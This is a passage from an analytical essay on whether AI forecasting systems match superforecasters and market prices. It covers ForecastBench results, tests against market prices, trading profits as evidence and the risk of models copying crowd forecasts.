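The claim that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters comes from *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The institute could not statistically distinguish the leading system, Cassi, from the superforecasters' median (p = 0.41), and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also qualified as reaching parity. On market questions, Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

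The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newer systems answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore has to adjust for question difficulty when it compares them, and it warns that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. Without shared questions, nobody can calculate how a blend of the two would have done. The institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, which would allow that calculation if both sides answer the same questions.

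Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. Its objection still matters for blending, because a better human forecast would leave less room for a model to improve it.

Comparing models with superforecasters also doesn't show whether either improves on the market price. A pseudonymous analyst tested 527 ForecastBench entries on market questions (Dominus 2026, in *The Copier Line*). Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

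The test uses the price on the due date, ten days after the price that forecasters were shown, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the earlier price. On questions where both prices are known, the later one scored 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084. A forecast that copied the price in the prompt would therefore have scored about 0.008 worse than the later price. Some of the 442 entries may have improved on the price they were shown and still scored worse than the later one.

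Cassi scored 0.022 better than the later price (interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters scored 0.017 better. Dominus argues that these results don't need the correction because other people had already singled out both forecasters. But the institute had singled out Cassi for its high score, probably on some of the same questions, so luck may still explain part of its lead. If the lead is real, the best blend of Cassi and the price would give Cassi more than half the weight.

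### Bridgewater's open markets

Alur and colleagues also tested their forecaster on markets that were still open. Every night from August 15 to August 21, 2025, they drew 250 markets at random from about 1,500. The forecaster had no access to market prices.

By August 26, 64 markets had closed. The system scored 0.100 on them and the market price scored 0.111, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. If the forecasts differed from the prices as much in these markets as in the open ones, the standard error of the difference is about 0.017, which is larger than the difference. The standard error may be larger still, because the 1,750 forecasts equal seven nights of 250, which suggests that the researchers counted some markets more than once.

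The study did not score a blend, but with the same assumed disagreement of 0.052, an equal average would have scored about 0.093, better than either forecast alone. The result is encouraging because no outcomes could leak, but the sample is small and includes only markets that closed within eleven days. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than a constant forecast of 50%, so its success depended on recent news.

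### Profit as evidence of information

A model that can trade profitably at market prices probably has information that the prices don't reflect, because a trade at a correct price earns nothing on average.

Profit is also directly related to the value of a blend. Suppose a trader buys one contract for every percentage point by which the model's forecast m is above the price c, and bets against the event in the same way when m is below c. With o as the outcome, the average profit per market in dollars is

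100 × average of (m − c)(o − c) = 50 × (disagreement − accuracy gap)

This is positive exactly when giving the model a small weight would improve on the price. The trader would have made about $1.50 per market before costs at the prices in Bridgewater's test on resolved markets, and would have lost about 40 cents on the last date in ForecastGym.

Real trading is harder because the trader pays transaction costs, buys at a higher price than she can sell at, and moves the price against herself when she places a large order. If a model's forecasts are worth one cent per contract and trading costs two, she loses money even though blending them with the market price would still improve the forecast. A lack of profit is therefore weak evidence that a model adds nothing.

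Profit after costs is stronger evidence, but it can have other sources. For instance, if long shots are overpriced, a trader can profit by always betting against them, without knowing anything about particular events. A trader may also profit by reacting to news a few minutes before everyone else, but that advantage would not help a blend that uses the price from an hour later.

The reported profits are anecdotal. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, the AI company that came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. Luck could easily produce such a gain. If a trader with no special information puts 1% of her money on each of 100 independent even-odds bets, her total return has a standard deviation of 10%.

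The newspaper also reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) recounts a similar claim from a founder Scott Alexander met at a conference, who credited his AI. If prices are fair, a trader without better information has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of such a gain, whatever the strategy. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation if the developer had been picked in advance, but people heard about this gain because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Among hundreds of thousands of accounts, a few could do this well by luck if enough of their owners gambled aggressively. Founders whose systems lost money also have little reason to mention it at conferences.

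Using such profits as evidence would require a complete record of trades, including losses and costs, from a strategy announced in advance. The record should also show which trades a person chose or overruled.

Profits also depend on how a system bets. Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing AI agents, let 56 agents bet on Polymarket during the football World Cup. It reports that 68% of them would have ended up with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own probabilities. In 24% of bets, an agent bet against the outcome its own reasoning supported. Such agents could lose money even if their forecasts would be useful in a blend.

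### Models and crowds that share information

Blending may become less useful as people and models rely on each other more. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's system like another professional who helps him improve his predictions. Both men work with companies that sell AI forecasts, and their accounts don't show how much models change skilled forecasters' predictions in general. In the only direct test described earlier, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts showed no clear movement towards the models' errors.

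Trading has a similar effect on market prices. If bots with the same information buy until the price matches their forecasts, a researcher who then adds a similar model's forecast to the price counts that information twice. The best weight on the model may fall to zero, but the price would be more accurate than before. A blend that shows no gain could therefore mean that the price already included the models' information. How far bots have moved prices is still unclear, since the reported profits are weak evidence of this.

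Models can also take their forecasts from the crowd. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the market price in the prompt. According to Dominus, they score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. Copying the price exactly would score 70.9. Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown.

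Neither result shows how the best systems work, because outside teams don't publish what information they give their models. Agreement with the market price doesn't prove that a model copied it, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0 or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree too. The superforecasters also saw the market price, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". Blending their forecasts with a model's could therefore count the same price twice.

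Removing the price from the prompt doesn't solve this if the model can search for the price. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market. In its written reasoning, the system cited Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices.

The Metaculus scores give a rough measure of how far apart professionals' and bots' forecasts are. The typical size of the bots' score on a question, ignoring its sign, fell from about 46 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 18 in spring 2026, then rose to about 32 in summer, assuming there were again around 100 questions. The fall could mean that professionals and bots increasingly rely on the same sources, or that the bots became more accurate. Metaculus could distinguish between these explanations by randomly choosing some professionals to work without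 language models and checking whether their forecasts improve the bots' forecasts more, when combined with them, than the other professionals' forecasts do.
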